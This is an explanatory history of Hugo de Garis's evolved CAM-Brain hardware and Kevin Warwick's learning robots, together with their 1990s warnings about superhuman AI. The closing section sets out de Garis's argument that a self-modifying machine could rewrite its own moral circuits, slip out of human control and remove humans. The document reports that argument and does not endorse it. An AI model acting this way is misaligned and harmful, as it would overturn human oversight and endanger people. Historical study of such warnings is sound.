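# 1990s Warnings About Dangerous AI From Builders of Evolved and Learning Neural Machines: Hugo de Garis and Kevin Warwick

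## Who were Hugo de Garis and Kevin Warwick, and what was the state of neural networks in the 1990s?

In the 1990s, the Australian researcher Hugo de Garis and the English researcher Kevin Warwick worked with artificial neural networks and told the public that intelligent machines might end human dominance on Earth. An artificial neural network is a set of simple connected units whose behaviour depends on the pattern and strength of their connections. De Garis spent most of the decade in Kyoto, where he tried to evolve an "artificial brain" out of thousands of small networks in special hardware. Warwick ran the Department of Cybernetics at the University of Reading, where his group built small wheeled robots that learned to move about.

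### Two careers

De Garis was born in Sydney in 1947, earned his first degrees in applied mathematics and theoretical physics, and sailed for England at about 23. De Garis (2001) writes in a draft of *The Artilect War* that he tutored Cambridge undergraduates in mathematics, took computer jobs in industry, grew bored with them, and at 40 began a doctorate in AI at the University of Brussels. He moved to Japan in 1992 for a postdoctoral post in Tsukuba and in 1993 joined a laboratory of the Advanced Telecommunications Research Institute in Kyoto. There he announced that he would build a brain of a billion artificial neurons by 2001, a plan called the CAM-Brain project. He left at the end of 1999, continued the work in Brussels, and then went to Utah State University.

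De Garis already had experience with publicity. In the 1980s he campaigned in the European media for what he called "masculism", a men's counterpart to feminism, and by his own count appeared more than 150 times in half a dozen countries. He later wrote that the campaign had taught him he could push a new ideology to the media.

Warwick, born in Coventry in 1954, left school at 16 and worked for six years as a telephone apprentice and technician. In *Professor Kevin Warwick* (Abram, 2019), an interview for the Archives of IT, he recalls getting through A-level physics by reading an 800-page textbook in his coffee breaks. By his own account, he left the telephone service in 1976 to start his first degree at Aston University, though some short biographies give 1976 as the year he earned it. He then took a doctorate at Imperial College London in computer control, the engineering of systems in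 which a computer controls a heater or a robot arm while keeping it stable. At Newcastle, from 1982 to 1985, he helped win a large European grant for a robot that would look over a pot of mixed parts, choose a bolt or a screw and pick it up. After posts at the universities of Oxford and Warwick, he moved to Reading in 1988 as professor and head of a department with about seven academics and too few students. He is best known for later having a chip put in his arm in 1998 and an electrode array in a nerve in 2002.

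### When the warnings began

De Garis introduces himself in *The Artilect War* as the head of a group that builds artificial brains and as a man frightened by where work like his own may lead. His fear came before he built the machine, although a reader would naturally assume from this introduction that it came afterwards.

In *What If AI Succeeds?*, published in *AI Magazine* on 15 June 1989, de Garis (1989) asked whether humans or "artilects" would be the dominant species of the next century and called for a world conference on the question. "Artilect", his abbreviation of "artificial intellect", means a machine far more intelligent than humans. A companion essay, *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990), is marked "written May 1989" but cites the magazine article, so it is unclear which he wrote first. Both date from the first half of 1989, when he was a doctoral student, four years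 before his brain project began. By his own dating, he took up the evolution of neural networks in about that year, and none of the networks in his thesis had more than 16 neurons.

The essay outlines most of the later book. De Garis describes machines that modify themselves beyond human understanding, and a war between "Cosmists", who want to build them, and "Terras" (later "Terrans"), who want to stop it. He mentions no machine of his own. He bases the forecast on the revival in the 1980s of neural network research, then called connectionism, and on the pace of progress in microelectronics. One source of the confusion may be the copy that circulates online, which comes from his Kyoto web page and carries the address of his "Brain Builder Group", although he wrote the text before he had ever worked in Japan. The project may well have intensified his fear, and it certainly brought him journalists,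 but it cannot have been the fear's origin. De Garis hoped that his standing as a builder would help him raise the alarm, and added that the warning need not depend on his own work, because others would succeed if he failed to build a brain.

Warwick, as might be expected, worked on robots first and warned about them later. The earliest dated report found of a warning from him is *Machines 'could take over planet'* (Connor, 1995), which *The Independent* printed on 11 September 1995 after he spoke at the British Association, a body that holds a yearly public meeting on science. He had worked on robots for more than ten years by then, though he may have said similar things before. In March 1997 he made the case himself in the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, writing in *Come in humans, your time is up* (Warwick, 1997) that the human reign would end "before long".

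### Neural networks and their size

Each artificial neuron in a neural network takes in numbers from other neurons, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and sends out a signal that depends on the sum. De Garis gives the example of two neurons whose signals at some moment are 10.54 and 7.48. If the connection from neuron 1 to neuron 2 has a weight of 0.5, and the connection from neuron 2 back to itself has a weight of −0.25, neuron 2 receives 0.5 × 10.54 − 0.25 × 7.48 = 3.40. The same wiring behaves differently with other weights, so most of the work of making a network is finding good weights.

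The usual way to find the weights was, and still is, training. In backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized in 1986, the trainer feeds in an example whose correct output is known, measures how far the network's output is from it, and works out which way to adjust each weight to reduce the error. After many thousands of these adjustments, the network may do the job.

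De Garis recalls that neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s typically had tens to hundreds of neurons. He had some reason to favor a low figure, because he was contrasting it with the tens of millions that his own machine was meant to handle. His figure is about right for small research networks, but there were larger ones. The network that Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used in 1989 to read handwritten postal codes had 1,256 units and just under 10,000 independently adjustable weights. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, tens of millions of times as many as even the large networks of the period.

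### Evolving a network instead of training it

A genetic algorithm is a search method that keeps the best of many candidate designs, recombines and mutates them, and repeats. The score by which it ranks the candidates is their fitness. A toy case shows the whole procedure. Let the candidates be strings of six bits, and let the fitness of a string be the number of 1s in it. The algorithm starts with four random strings:

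| String | Bits | Fitness | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110100 | 3 | keep |
| B | 101101 | 4 | keep |
| C | 000100 | 1 | discard |
| D | 010010 | 2 | discard |

Selection keeps A and B. Crossover cuts both after the third bit and swaps the tails, which gives two children, 110101 and 101100. Mutation then flips occasional bits at random. In this example, it flips the third bit of the first child, making 111101 and raising its fitness to 5, and the first bit of the second child, making 001100 and lowering its fitness to 2. The new population is A, B and the two children. Its average fitness is 3.5, up from 2.5, and its best member beats anything in the first round, although nobody told the algorithm which bits to change. The next round discards the weaker child.

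Applying this to a neural network requires only a way to write the network as bits. For his doctorate, de Garis connected each of 16 neurons to all 16, including itself, which made 256 connections. He wrote each connection's weight as an 8-bit number, so a string of 2,048 bits described a complete network. He generated, say, 100 random strings, built the network that each one described, used its output signals to set the angles of a pair of simulated stick legs, and measured how far the legs walked. That distance was the string's fitness, and after a few tricks and many generations, the legs walked.

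The stick legs also show why someone would use a genetic algorithm when backpropagation was available. To train a network with backpropagation, an engineer has to know the right output. The engineer can see that the legs have covered more ground than before, but doesn't know what signal a particular neuron should have sent half a second into the third step. A genetic algorithm needs only a single score at the end. It also works on networks full of feedback loops, which made training much harder, and the bits it evolves can describe something other than a network. De Garis believed he was the first to evolve networks whose outputs changed over time; as far as he knew, earlier work had dealt only with fixed outputs.

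Each trial yields only one score, which is very little information, so the search needs many trials. Testing 100 strings over 200 generations, for example, takes 20,000 walks. The search also doesn't show why a successful string works. De Garis called setting up such searches "evolutionary engineering", by which he meant using evolution to build systems too complex to design or understand. He conceded that it was "a black art".

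De Garis first heard of the field-programmable gate array (FPGA) in the summer of 1992, from an engineer he knew at George Mason University in Virginia. An FPGA is a chip whose logic circuits can be rewired by loading new data. He saw at once that a genetic algorithm could evolve the string of bits that configures the chip. Each candidate would then be a real circuit running at electronic speed, rather than a slow simulation. Reconfigurable circuits are called evolvable hardware when a genetic algorithm, rather than a designer, finds their configuration.

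The second is the cellular automaton, a grid of cells, each of which updates its state by a fixed rule based on its current state and those of its neighbours. De Garis compares it to an endless chessboard with squares of many colours. A rule might be that a brown square with red to the north, yellow to the east, blue to the south and green to the west turns purple at the next clock tick. With thousands of such rules, coloured trails can grow across the board and carry signals, much as nerve fibres do. He liked the scheme because each cell needed only one byte of memory, and a good workstation of the time had a billion bytes.

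### Evolved circuits and learning robots

De Garis evolved his circuits, while Warwick's robots mainly learned by trial and error. People easily confuse the two methods because in both the builder does not write the behaviour. In an evolutionary search, each network's weights stay fixed while it runs. The algorithm changes the population from one generation to the next and discards most candidates. In trial-and-error learning, a single robot changes as it runs. After each move, its program registers whether the result was good or bad and makes that move more or less likely in the same situation.

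The two men's fears differ in the same way. De Garis worried about random changes to the structure of a mind, which no human could check in advance, while Warwick worried about what a machine might learn from experience. In the interview with Abram, he compares a learning robot to a small child whose parents cannot foresee its conclusions, and adds that the robot also has different senses. He insists that a machine does not have to be super-intelligent to be dangerous, and that a fairly simple one that learns the wrong thing is enough. He says he already thought along these lines in the 1980s, though he was recalling this more than thirty years later.

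Reading did some evolutionary work, but on the available record it was a sideline. The clearest case is Gershwyn, a genetic algorithm from the late 1990s that put together pop songs and mixed one for Manus, a band of Elvis Costello's four younger brothers. Warwick thought machine creativity would make news but found that hardly anyone was interested. By contrast, the University at Buffalo Reporter described a robot experiment with no population or breeding, in which "Happy" in New York State and "Bashful" in Reading took turns teaching each other about movement over the Internet. When Warwick spoke in 1995 of humans "evolving" a more intelligent form of life, as Connor reported, he was using the word loosely.

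### Who else was discussing superhuman AI

The idea was older than either man's warning. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing during the war, argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, forecast in his book *Mind Children* (1988) that robots would succeed humanity, and he looked forward to it. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, told a NASA symposium in 1993 that superhuman intelligence was likely within thirty years and that the human era would end soon after. De Garis used Good's term in the subtitle of his 1990 essay, but the essay's reference list does not include Good, Moravec or Vinge. He may have found the term in Christopher Evans's popular book *The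 Mighty Micro*, which is on the list.

The early AI-risk community formed largely around such writings. It consisted of people who discussed superhuman AI and its dangers on mailing lists, at small institutes and in print from the 1990s to about 2010. Its main meeting place in the 1990s was the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to use technology to overcome human limits. Anders Sandberg, Robin Hanson, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote there, and in 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, one of the first organisations devoted to the subject. Members of the list knew of de Garis, and in a June 2000 message headed *Re: Hugo de Garis*, Bryan Moss (2000) argued with Sandberg about how much credit de Garis deserved.

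## How did de Garis try to evolve an artificial brain, and what came of it?

De Garis wanted to evolve small neural networks, each for a single function, one at a time and then wire thousands of these "modules," as he called them, together. For the plan to work, he had to evolve modules quickly, and they had to do something useful once connected. He and his collaborators spent most of the 1990s on speed, and by 2000 they had a special computer that could evolve a module in seconds. They made much less progress on connecting modules, and the project never produced a working brain.

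### Lizzy

After the stick legs, de Garis simulated a four-legged creature called Lizzy. *CAM-Brain: ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* (de Garis, 1996) describes how he evolved a separate module for each behaviour: walking straight, turning left, turning right, pecking at food and mating. Each module's outputs changed over time and set the angles of the legs. To switch behaviours, he fed the current module's outputs into the next module's inputs, so that the movement stayed smooth.

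He then evolved modules that detected properties such as a signal's frequency, its strength, or the difference in strength between two signals. Other modules worked like if-then rules and turned the detectors' outputs into a choice of behaviour. With these modules, Lizzy could detect prey, mates and predators. It could then approach prey to eat it, approach a mate to mate with it, or turn away from a predator and flee.

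De Garis writes that he succeeded in evolving virtually every network he tried, and that this convinced him he could build something much larger. He wanted a robot kitten with a thousand behaviours, but each new module slowed the simulation on his Macintosh II, and at about a dozen modules it became impractical. He concluded that he needed a faster machine, which shaped the next ten years of his work.

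Lizzy is also the closest de Garis is known to have come to the kind of brain he had in mind, since its modules did work together. But it had only about a dozen modules, and only one at a time drove the legs.

### Networks that grow

De Garis hoped eventually to evolve circuits directly in chips. Evolvable hardware was too new for that in the early 1990s, so he turned to cellular automata.

A cellular automaton has only cells and rules, so de Garis had to write rules that made the cells behave like nerve fibres. His basic structure was a trail three cells wide, in which the outer cells formed a sheath and the middle ones carried signals. He numbered the states a cell could be in, and one of his rules changes a cell from state 1 to state 5 if the cell on its left is in state 5 and the cells above, below and to the right are in state 2. This moves the 5 one cell to the right along the trail.

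Some of these signals were growth signals. When one reached the end of a trail, it made the trail lengthen, turn left, turn right or fork in one of three ways, depending on the signal. De Garis wrote all the rules by hand, and they never changed. The genetic algorithm mutated and recombined the sequence in which growth signals entered the trail. This sequence was the "chromosome", and changing it changed how the trails grew.

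Once growth had stopped, the same trails worked as a neural network. Axons carried signals away from neurons, and dendrites carried signals towards them. Where an axon had run into a dendrite, the two formed a synapse that passed signals from the axon to the dendrite. A signal kept its strength along the axon but weakened steadily along the dendrite, so a synapse far from the receiving neuron had less effect than one close by. Distance therefore served the same purpose as weights in an ordinary network, and the algorithm could change the distances by changing how the trails grew.

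The rules had to cover every way two trails could collide. De Garis forced the trails onto a coarse grid to reduce the number of cases, but he still needed 11,000 rules for the two-dimensional version, which he finished in the summer of 1994. On a flat surface, trails can't pass over one another, and neurons soon get hemmed in. A brain needs long connections, so he started again in three dimensions. He expected to need about 150,000 rules and had written more than 160,000 by April 1996. Each rule had to work in all 24 orientations of a cube, which brought the total to nearly 4 million. De Garis and Korkin (2001) later gave the three-dimensional figure as just over 60,000 in *An artificial brain* and did not explain the difference.

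In a few experiments with the flat version, he evolved networks that produced a steady signal, networks that oscillated at a chosen frequency, and a artificial retina of 16 neurons that detected the speed and direction of a moving line. Growing and testing a single four-neuron network took 6.6 minutes on his workstation, so a run of 100 generations of ten candidates would take 4.6 days.

MIT had built a computer for cellular automata, the CAM-8, that could update 200 million cells a second. De Garis calculated that it would cut those 4.6 days to about 50 seconds. He assumed that chips would be 16 times denser and 16 times faster by 2001, and estimated that the billion neurons he had promised for that year would take 19 months to evolve, or about two months with 100 machines.

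This calculation accounts only for the number of cells. It keeps the search at ten candidates and 100 generations whether the network has four neurons or a billion, and none of his experiments gave him reason to think so small a search would be enough. He did call the figures lower bounds and noted that they left out the time people would spend thinking.

He also used the word "brain" loosely. In 1996 the CAM-8 grew about 100,000 neurons, which the group printed as a poster of eight square metres, and in the same paper he refers to "today's 100,000-neuron artificial brain". The neurons had grown their connections, but de Garis reports no task that the network performed.

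### Simplifying the neuron

An FPGA could not hold thousands of rules, so in 1996 the group turned to a much simpler model called CoDi, short for "collect and distribute". De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000) describe it in detail in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*. De Garis and Katsunori Shimohara were colleagues at ATR, an institute in Kyoto, and Michael Korkin was an engineer who had founded a company named Genobyte in Boulder, Colorado. The three wrote the report in December 1998, before the machine existed, and ATR issued it in April 2000.

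A CoDi module is a cube of 24 × 24 × 24 cells, or 13,824. Each cell is blank or is part of a neuron, an axon or a dendrite. A dendrite cell collects signals from its neighbours and passes them to one cell, while an axon cell takes a signal from one cell and distributes it to its neighbours. Opposite faces of the cube connect, so a trail that leaves through the top re-enters at the bottom.

The growth phase comes first. The chromosome supplies six bits for each cell, one per face, which guide the trails as they spread. Each block of 2 × 2 × 3 cells has only one place where a neuron can sit, so the cube has room for 1,152 neurons. In de Garis and Korkin's account, one bit for each place determines whether it holds a neuron, and another six determine whether signals arriving at each of its faces count for or against firing. The total is 13,824 × 6 + 1,152 × 7 = 91,008 bits, the chromosome length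 that de Garis and colleagues give for the machine. At each clock tick, the neurons and trails turn neighbouring blank cells into more axon or dendrite, and each new cell records which neighbour it grew from. The cube is full after several hundred ticks.

In the signalling phase, each cell sends either a 1 (a pulse) or a 0 at every tick. A pulse travels out along an axon, crosses to a dendrite where the two touch, and follows the recorded directions back to the dendrite's neuron. There it adds 1 to a counter or subtracts 1 from it. If the counter passes a threshold, usually 2, the neuron fires a pulse and the counter resets to zero.

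A signal in the older model could have hundreds of different strengths, but a pulse in the simplified CoDi model always counts as plus or minus one. De Garis and colleagues chose one-bit signals because that was what the chips of 1998 could hold. They called the restriction "rather severe" and accepted that it might have reduced evolvability, their term for how readily a model yields the behaviour an engineer asks for. De Garis remembered that the networks in his thesis, with signals of eight to ten bits, had evolved remarkably well. He was giving up some of what had made Lizzy succeed in order to gain speed, and he couldn't know how much until the machine was running.

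### The CAM-Brain Machine

Work on the CAM-Brain Machine (CBM) started in January 1997, according to de Garis's talk abstract *ATR's Artificial Brain Project*. Korkin's company built the machine around 72 FPGAs. Each chip holds a block of 4 × 6 × 8 cells, and the 72 together hold exactly one module. All the cells in the module update at the same time, up to 11 million times a second, for a maximum of 152 billion cell updates a second.

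The CBM works in two modes. In evolution mode, it grows and tests candidate modules, an attached ordinary PC selects the best as parents, and the CBM crosses and mutates them. In run mode, it acts as the brain. Its memory holds up to 32,768 finished modules, which the chips run one at a time for 96 ticks each, saving each module's output pulses before loading the next. An engineer decides in advance which module's output goes to which module's input.

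With 1,152 neurons in each of 32,768 modules, the brain could have 37.7 million neurons. *CoDi Technique* (1999), by Buller, Chodakowski and colleagues, who worked with the same model at ATR and in Gdansk, reports 64,640 modules and 74.5 million neurons for a later version, with a somewhat slower rate of 131 billion updates a second. The *Guinness Book of World Records* listed the CBM for 2001 as the world's most complex artificial brain, based on the 74.5 million figure. That figure was the machine's capacity, the number of neurons there would be if somebody evolved all 64,640 modules and filled every possible place in each.

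It is also doubtful whether a full brain would have run fast enough. De Garis and colleagues state that a robot needs each module to run for 50 to 100 ticks, 10 to 20 times a second. The CBM could do this for 10,000 modules, running each about 11 times a second. With 32,768 modules, each would get 288 ticks a second by their figures, enough to run three times, and modules in the larger version would run little more than once a second. A robot kitten with a full-sized brain would have reacted slowly, unless most of its modules handled tasks that were not urgent.

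### How the machine scored a circuit

A module outputs a string of 1s and 0s, but engineers find it much easier to think in curves, such as the angle of a knee over time. The group needed a way to read a string of pulses as a curve. They tried counting the pulses over a period, but this was too slow because they expected signals to pass through 20 or 30 modules in a row, and the delays would add up. They also tried counting how many outputs fired at once, but the result was jerky.

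They settled on a filter, a short list of numbers that every pulse adds to the output, starting at the tick when the pulse arrives. Their simplified example uses the filter 1, 4, 9, 5, −2 and the pulse string 1101001, which has pulses at ticks 0, 1, 3 and 6:

| Tick | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse at tick 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 | −2 | | | | | | |
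| Pulse at tick 1 | | 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 | −2 | | | | | |
| Pulse at tick 3 | | | | 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 | −2 | | | |
| Pulse at tick 6 | | | | | | | 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 | −2 |
| Output | 1 | 5 | 13 | 15 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 5 | −2 |

The bottom row is the curve. The CBM compares it with a target curve supplied by the engineer and adds up the differences, ignoring their signs. If the target for the first four ticks were 2, 5, 12 and 15, the differences would be 1, 0, 1 and 0, for a total error of 2. The smaller the total error over the whole test, the higher the module's fitness.

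Inputs need the opposite conversion, from a curve to pulses. The procedure goes through the curve tick by tick and checks whether the filter's numbers fit underneath it. Where they fit, it places a pulse and subtracts the filter from the curve. Applied to the bottom row of the table, it gives back 1101001. In one test on an arbitrary curve, converting to pulses and back produced an error of about 2%, although the method worked less well when the curve came near zero or changed quickly.

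### Was it as fast as advertised?

De Garis and colleagues advertise a machine that evolves a module "in about a second", but by their own figures a full run would take longer. At the upper end, they would test 100 candidates in each of 600 generations, or 60,000 tests in all. Each test takes up to 1,000 ticks, and each tick updates 13,824 cells, so the run needs about 829 billion cell updates. The CAM-8 would take 69 minutes to do this. The CBM would take about 5.5 seconds at 152 billion updates a second, or just over 6 seconds at the later figure of 131 billion.

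A run of 100 candidates over 100 generations would take about a second, so the claim is fair for a small search. The difference matters little to the plan, because at 5.5 seconds each, evolving all 32,768 modules would take about 50 hours, whereas the CAM-8 would have needed more than four years.

People would have been far slower. De Garis and colleagues estimated that an engineer would need half an hour to think up a module's task, its inputs, its target output and its links to other modules. At that rate, four engineers could specify a 32,000-module brain in two years. De Garis and Korkin later wanted 16 people to do 64,000 modules in the same time, half as many per person. Even this looks optimistic, because half an hour leaves no time for second attempts, and de Garis and colleagues warn that not every module evolves as one would wish.

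### What the modules could do

The group evolved most of its published modules in software, on ordinary computers that imitated the CBM, while they waited for the machine. The first six in this table come from de Garis and colleagues and the last two from Buller and colleagues:

| Module | Task | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | Fire when exactly one of two inputs is on | 240 of 256 output bits correct |
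| Timer | Stay off for 30 ticks, on for 20, off for 20 | Perfect |
| Longer timer | Switch on and off over five periods | 0.957 out of 1 |
| Switchable module | Fire often unless a control input is on | 42 more pulses in 90 ticks with the control off |
| Pattern detector | Fire more for one of two repeating patterns | 48 more pulses in 90 ticks |
| Line detector | Fire more for a moving line than for random dots | 35 more pulses in 90 ticks |
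| Frequency-to-delay converter | Wait longer before firing if the input pulses are further apart | 0.974 out of 1 |
| Erasable memory | Start firing after four pulses on one input, stop after four on another | Perfect |

Some of these results are better than they look. The exclusive-or module lost most of its 16 missing bits because signals take time to cross the cube. The timer evolved in about 150 generations, and in about 50 once the group packed in more neurons. De Garis and colleagues suggest that the algorithm could search a chromosome of some 90,000 bits this quickly because there may be so many good solutions that it soon runs into one.

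The best evidence is for the memory module, because Buller and colleagues tested it on 32 examples not used to evolve it. It also responded correctly to three pulses in a row, although the task did not require this. The team scored the frequency-to-delay converter only on the examples used to evolve it, so its score of 0.974 is weak evidence of how it would handle a new input.

De Garis and colleagues were proudest of the line detector. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had won a Nobel Prize partly for finding cells in a cat's brain that respond to lines with a particular orientation and motion, and the group felt it had evolved an artificial counterpart. But the module only had to distinguish a line moving downwards from dots that appeared at random. The group reports no test with a line moving upwards or sideways, so the module may have been responding to any regular pattern. They could not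 settle this by inspecting the circuit, because they admit they had no idea how it worked.

A further reservation about the software results is that the group ran most of these experiments before it chose the filter method described above, which was built into the CBM's hardware. In those earlier experiments, it specified the outputs directly as bits. De Garis and colleagues show a few modules evolved with the filter, including one that traced three periods of a sine wave and one that halved its input. However, De Garis and Korkin show a module that follows an irregular target curve fairly well for a while and then diverges from it. They took this as the limit of what one module could hold, and proposed to cover longer behaviours by having several modules take turns.

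*Early experiments on the CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)* (de Garis, De Penning and colleagues, 2001) and *Initial evolvability experiments on the CAM-brain machines (CBMs)* (de Garis, Buller and colleagues, 2001) present some of the first evolution runs on the machine itself, with modules of about 1,000 neurons.

Buller and colleagues acknowledged that ordinary neural networks could already read handwriting and steer cars, while CoDi could convert a frequency into a delay or serve as a simple memory. They argued that the Wright brothers' aeroplane had also compared badly with a train, and that CoDi systems could grow almost without limit by adding modules. This comparison assumes that joining modules would produce new abilities, which they still had to show. The Wrights' first aeroplane was small but could fly, so the equivalent would have been a brain of ten or twenty modules that did something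 no single module could do. Neither group had reported one.

### The robot kitten

The brain was to control a robot kitten called Robokoneko, Japanese for "robot child cat". The design was about 25 cm long, with 23 motors, a camera, microphones and a radio link to the CBM. De Garis and his colleagues acknowledged choosing a kitten partly for publicity. Anyone could see whether it behaved like a kitten, and they hoped press attention would bring funding after 2001. On a visit to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in January 1999, de Garis said he would consider the kitten a success if it kept an average person amused for half an hour (Bashor 1999, *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware*).

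He told Bashor that the machine would be ready in about two months and the kitten within a couple of years. His task for 1999 was to design the brain, starting with one module and then going to 10, 50 and eventually 32,000. But research use of the CBM began only in December 1999. De Garis and Korkin, apparently writing in 2000, still expected to begin with single modules, and the kitten was still about two years away. By the end of 1998, de Garis and colleagues had also cut their target from a billion neurons to at most 40 million, though they added that a billion was "still reachable if we really want".

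*Genobyte's Brain thinks for itself*, a short business article, describes a simulated cat that walked, jumped and pranced across Korkin's monitor, and attributes its movements to the CBM's neural network. But Korkin said in the article that the chromosome was the sequence of motor actions, which would mean that a genetic algorithm had evolved the movements directly, without a neural network. This fits the plan he and de Garis described elsewhere, which was to evolve the kitten's movements in commercial simulation software and then use the results as target curves for modules. The cat on the monitor was therefore probably an example of what the brain would have to learn, not something the brain had produced. Nobody seems to have built a robot kitten controlled by a CBM.

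### How the project ended

From February 2000, de Garis worked at Starlab, a private research laboratory in Brussels, where he briefly had a CBM of his own. In *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*, a message to the Extropians list, Broderick (2002) passed on de Garis's account of what happened to it.

Starlab bought the machine for half a million dollars and received it in the summer of 2000. The building's air conditioning was inadequate, and the power often failed when someone switched the machine on. De Garis thought this convinced Starlab's chief executive that the machine was a dud. He says it worked well after the laboratory moved to a better building, but by then the chief executive had stopped reading his emails about it and had not paid the full price. The "hardware colleague" who had designed it, evidently Korkin, switched it off over the internet, using the access he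 had for updating its software. De Garis had $100,000 of his own money in Starlab and did not want to press the chief executive to pay. He left for his summer conferences expecting a loan to solve the problem, and Starlab went bankrupt in June 2001.

De Garis had seen the machine run for about a month. He insisted that it evolved modules in a few seconds, and called this "breath taking". He said one of the four CBMs was in Japan, two were in Europe and one was with his former colleague, and guessed that those in the laboratories were sitting unused. He thought the artificial brain "could have happened in 2001/2002" without the quarrel and the bankruptcy.

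### Why no brain resulted

De Garis's account explains why the machine in Brussels stopped, and there is no reason to doubt the main events, although he is hardly neutral about the people involved. He does not mention that Xilinx had stopped making the FPGA the CBM depended on, so only a few more CBMs could be built to the same design. A month is also very little time to learn to use a new kind of computer.

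There was also a CBM in Japan, which the bankruptcy of a Belgian company did not affect. ATR closed de Garis's old laboratory in February 2001, but *ATR artificial brain project* (Buller, Joachimczak and Liu, 2005), a progress report for 2004, records that artificial-brain research continued at ATR without him. ATR is not known to have produced a brain of thousands of evolved modules either. The report cites *Handcrafting pulsed neural networks for the CAM-brain machine*, in which Eeckhaut and Van Campenhout (2003), as the title indicates, designed networks for the CBM by hand, although de Garis had built the machine so that nobody would have to.

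The more basic difficulty, which de Garis had recognized and postponed, was how to evolve modules that would work together. In 1996 he asked whether he should evolve one module, freeze it, evolve another and then evolve the connections between them, or evolve both modules together. He also asked whether each module would need a wall around it. He wrote that he had no clear answers or experience in these matters, and that the answers would come from using the tool. Two years later, he and his colleagues could offer only ideas for systems of about a dozen modules, such as one that would recognize capital letters. Even there, they thought getting the modules to agree on the best-matching letter "might not be trivial".

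Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew de Garis slightly, described another problem in *Hugo de Garis*, a friendly profile from about 2001. To evolve a module on the CBM, the engineer has to specify the exact output it should give for each input, and Goertzel doubted that one could describe many important kinds of learning this way. His example was learning to interact with other minds, where there is often no single right output.

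Goertzel's objection can be taken further. Evolving the stick legs had required only a single score, the distance walked. The CBM's scoring unit could only compare an output with a target curve, so somebody had to know the right curve beforehand, as in ordinary training. For the kitten's legs, the group could get the curves from simulation software, at software speed. But there was nothing to simulate for the modules that would combine what the kitten saw and heard and decide what it should do. An engineer would have had to invent the right signal for each of thousands of places inside a brain that did not exist yet.

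Scoring a whole brain instead, by how well the kitten behaved, would have wasted the machine's speed. If each trial lasted one minute, the 60,000 trials in a single run would take about six weeks.

Small errors would also have added up. An engineer evolves a module on clean, well-chosen inputs, but in a brain it receives whatever the other modules put out. Suppose that each module passes on a correct signal 95% of the time, roughly the standard of the longer timer. If the errors are independent and nothing corrects them, a signal that goes through 20 modules in a row will arrive intact only about 36% of the time. Engineers deal with this in ordinary electronics by making each part extremely reliable and by tracing faults when they occur. De Garis's engineers would have had trouble tracing a fault through modules that nobody understood. (He also thought that evolved black boxes were dangerous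 in themselves, for reasons that belong to his warnings.)

De Garis argued for evolutionary engineering because he thought a brain was too complex to design, and in 1996 he still hoped that the connections between modules might evolve too. But by 1998 the plan was for people to design the whole architecture of up to 32,000 modules and for the machine to evolve the modules themselves, which was the easier part. De Garis and colleagues said that designing the architecture was probably the biggest challenge left.

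When Goertzel asked him about AI in general, de Garis was less optimistic than his timetable for the kitten suggested. He said real AI was "still many decades away" because nobody knew how the brain stores a memory or what an idea is, and because existing tools were too primitive. These gaps in knowledge and tools explain the outcome better than the bankruptcy does.

### Utah and China

De Garis concluded that he needed another machine and that this time he should not depend on anyone else to build it. At Utah State University, where he worked from 2001 to 2006, he and his assistants learned to program FPGAs themselves. According to the account Broderick passed on, de Garis expected a second-generation brain to be only a few years away.

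By then he had also become interested in quantum computing. A genetic algorithm can test only a sample of the 2^N possible chromosomes of N bits. De Garis wrote that his group had found quantum algorithms that would measure the fitness of all 2^N at once, and he predicted that quantum computing would largely kill off evolutionary computation. This was far too optimistic. A quantum computer can hold all the candidates in a combined state, but a measurement yields only one of them. The best general search method, which Lov Grover published in 1996, still needs about 2^(N/2) steps. For the 2,048-bit strings of de Garis's doctoral work, that is 2^1024, a number with more than 300 digits. No quantum computer of the time could have run such a search.

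In 2006 he moved to China, where he taught at Wuhan University and Xiamen University and returned to working on evolved modules. In 2008 he received a four-year grant of 3 million yuan, then about $436,000, to build what would be China's first artificial brain. The grant was less than Starlab had agreed to pay for a single CBM. He retired in late 2010, before the grant ended, and that November published a book about his method, *Artificial Brains: An Evolved Neural Net Module Approach*.

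## Why did de Garis think evolved machines could not be kept friendly?

In his 1990 essay *The 21st. Century Artilect*, de Garis worried particularly about a machine "so smart that it is capable of modifying itself", which he called the "Darwinian artilect". It would try out changes to its own structure and keep the ones that worked, so it would evolve without an engineer. He thought it rather naive to expect such a machine to obey human commands. He accepted that engineers would build machines that showed real intelligence and stayed totally obedient, but he refused to call those artilects.

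### The argument in six steps

De Garis wrote the essay as continuous prose and left some of the steps implicit. In order, they are:

1. Connectionism will make brain-like machines possible within one or two human generations. Neurophysiologists will experiment on these machines instead of on living brains, and engineers will use what they learn to build better ones.
2. A sufficiently advanced machine will experiment on its own structure. Genes fix the architecture of a human brain, whereas an electronic machine can add components and redesign itself, with signals about a million times faster. Each redesign makes the next one better and quicker.
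3. Nothing judges the machine's top-level structures. Any machine is finite, so at some level it has "givens" that no higher level evaluates. If it changes these, it has no standard for deciding whether the change is an improvement. Living things have the same problem, and for them the standard is survival. It is "just possible", de Garis writes, that artilects will have no alternative.
4. Humans cannot foresee what a change will do. The changes are random and chancy, and understanding their implications takes more intelligence than humans have.
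5. Moral attitudes are physical structures like any others, so an artilect's "moral circuits" may change too. It might lose its sympathy for humans and, if materials ran short, decide to remove them.
6. Rules installed at the start therefore give no lasting protection. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots three laws, which told them not to harm humans, to obey them and to protect themselves, in that order of priority. De Garis thought these laws inappropriate for machines that make random changes to themselves.

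He concluded that humans could never be sure artilects would remain favourable to them.

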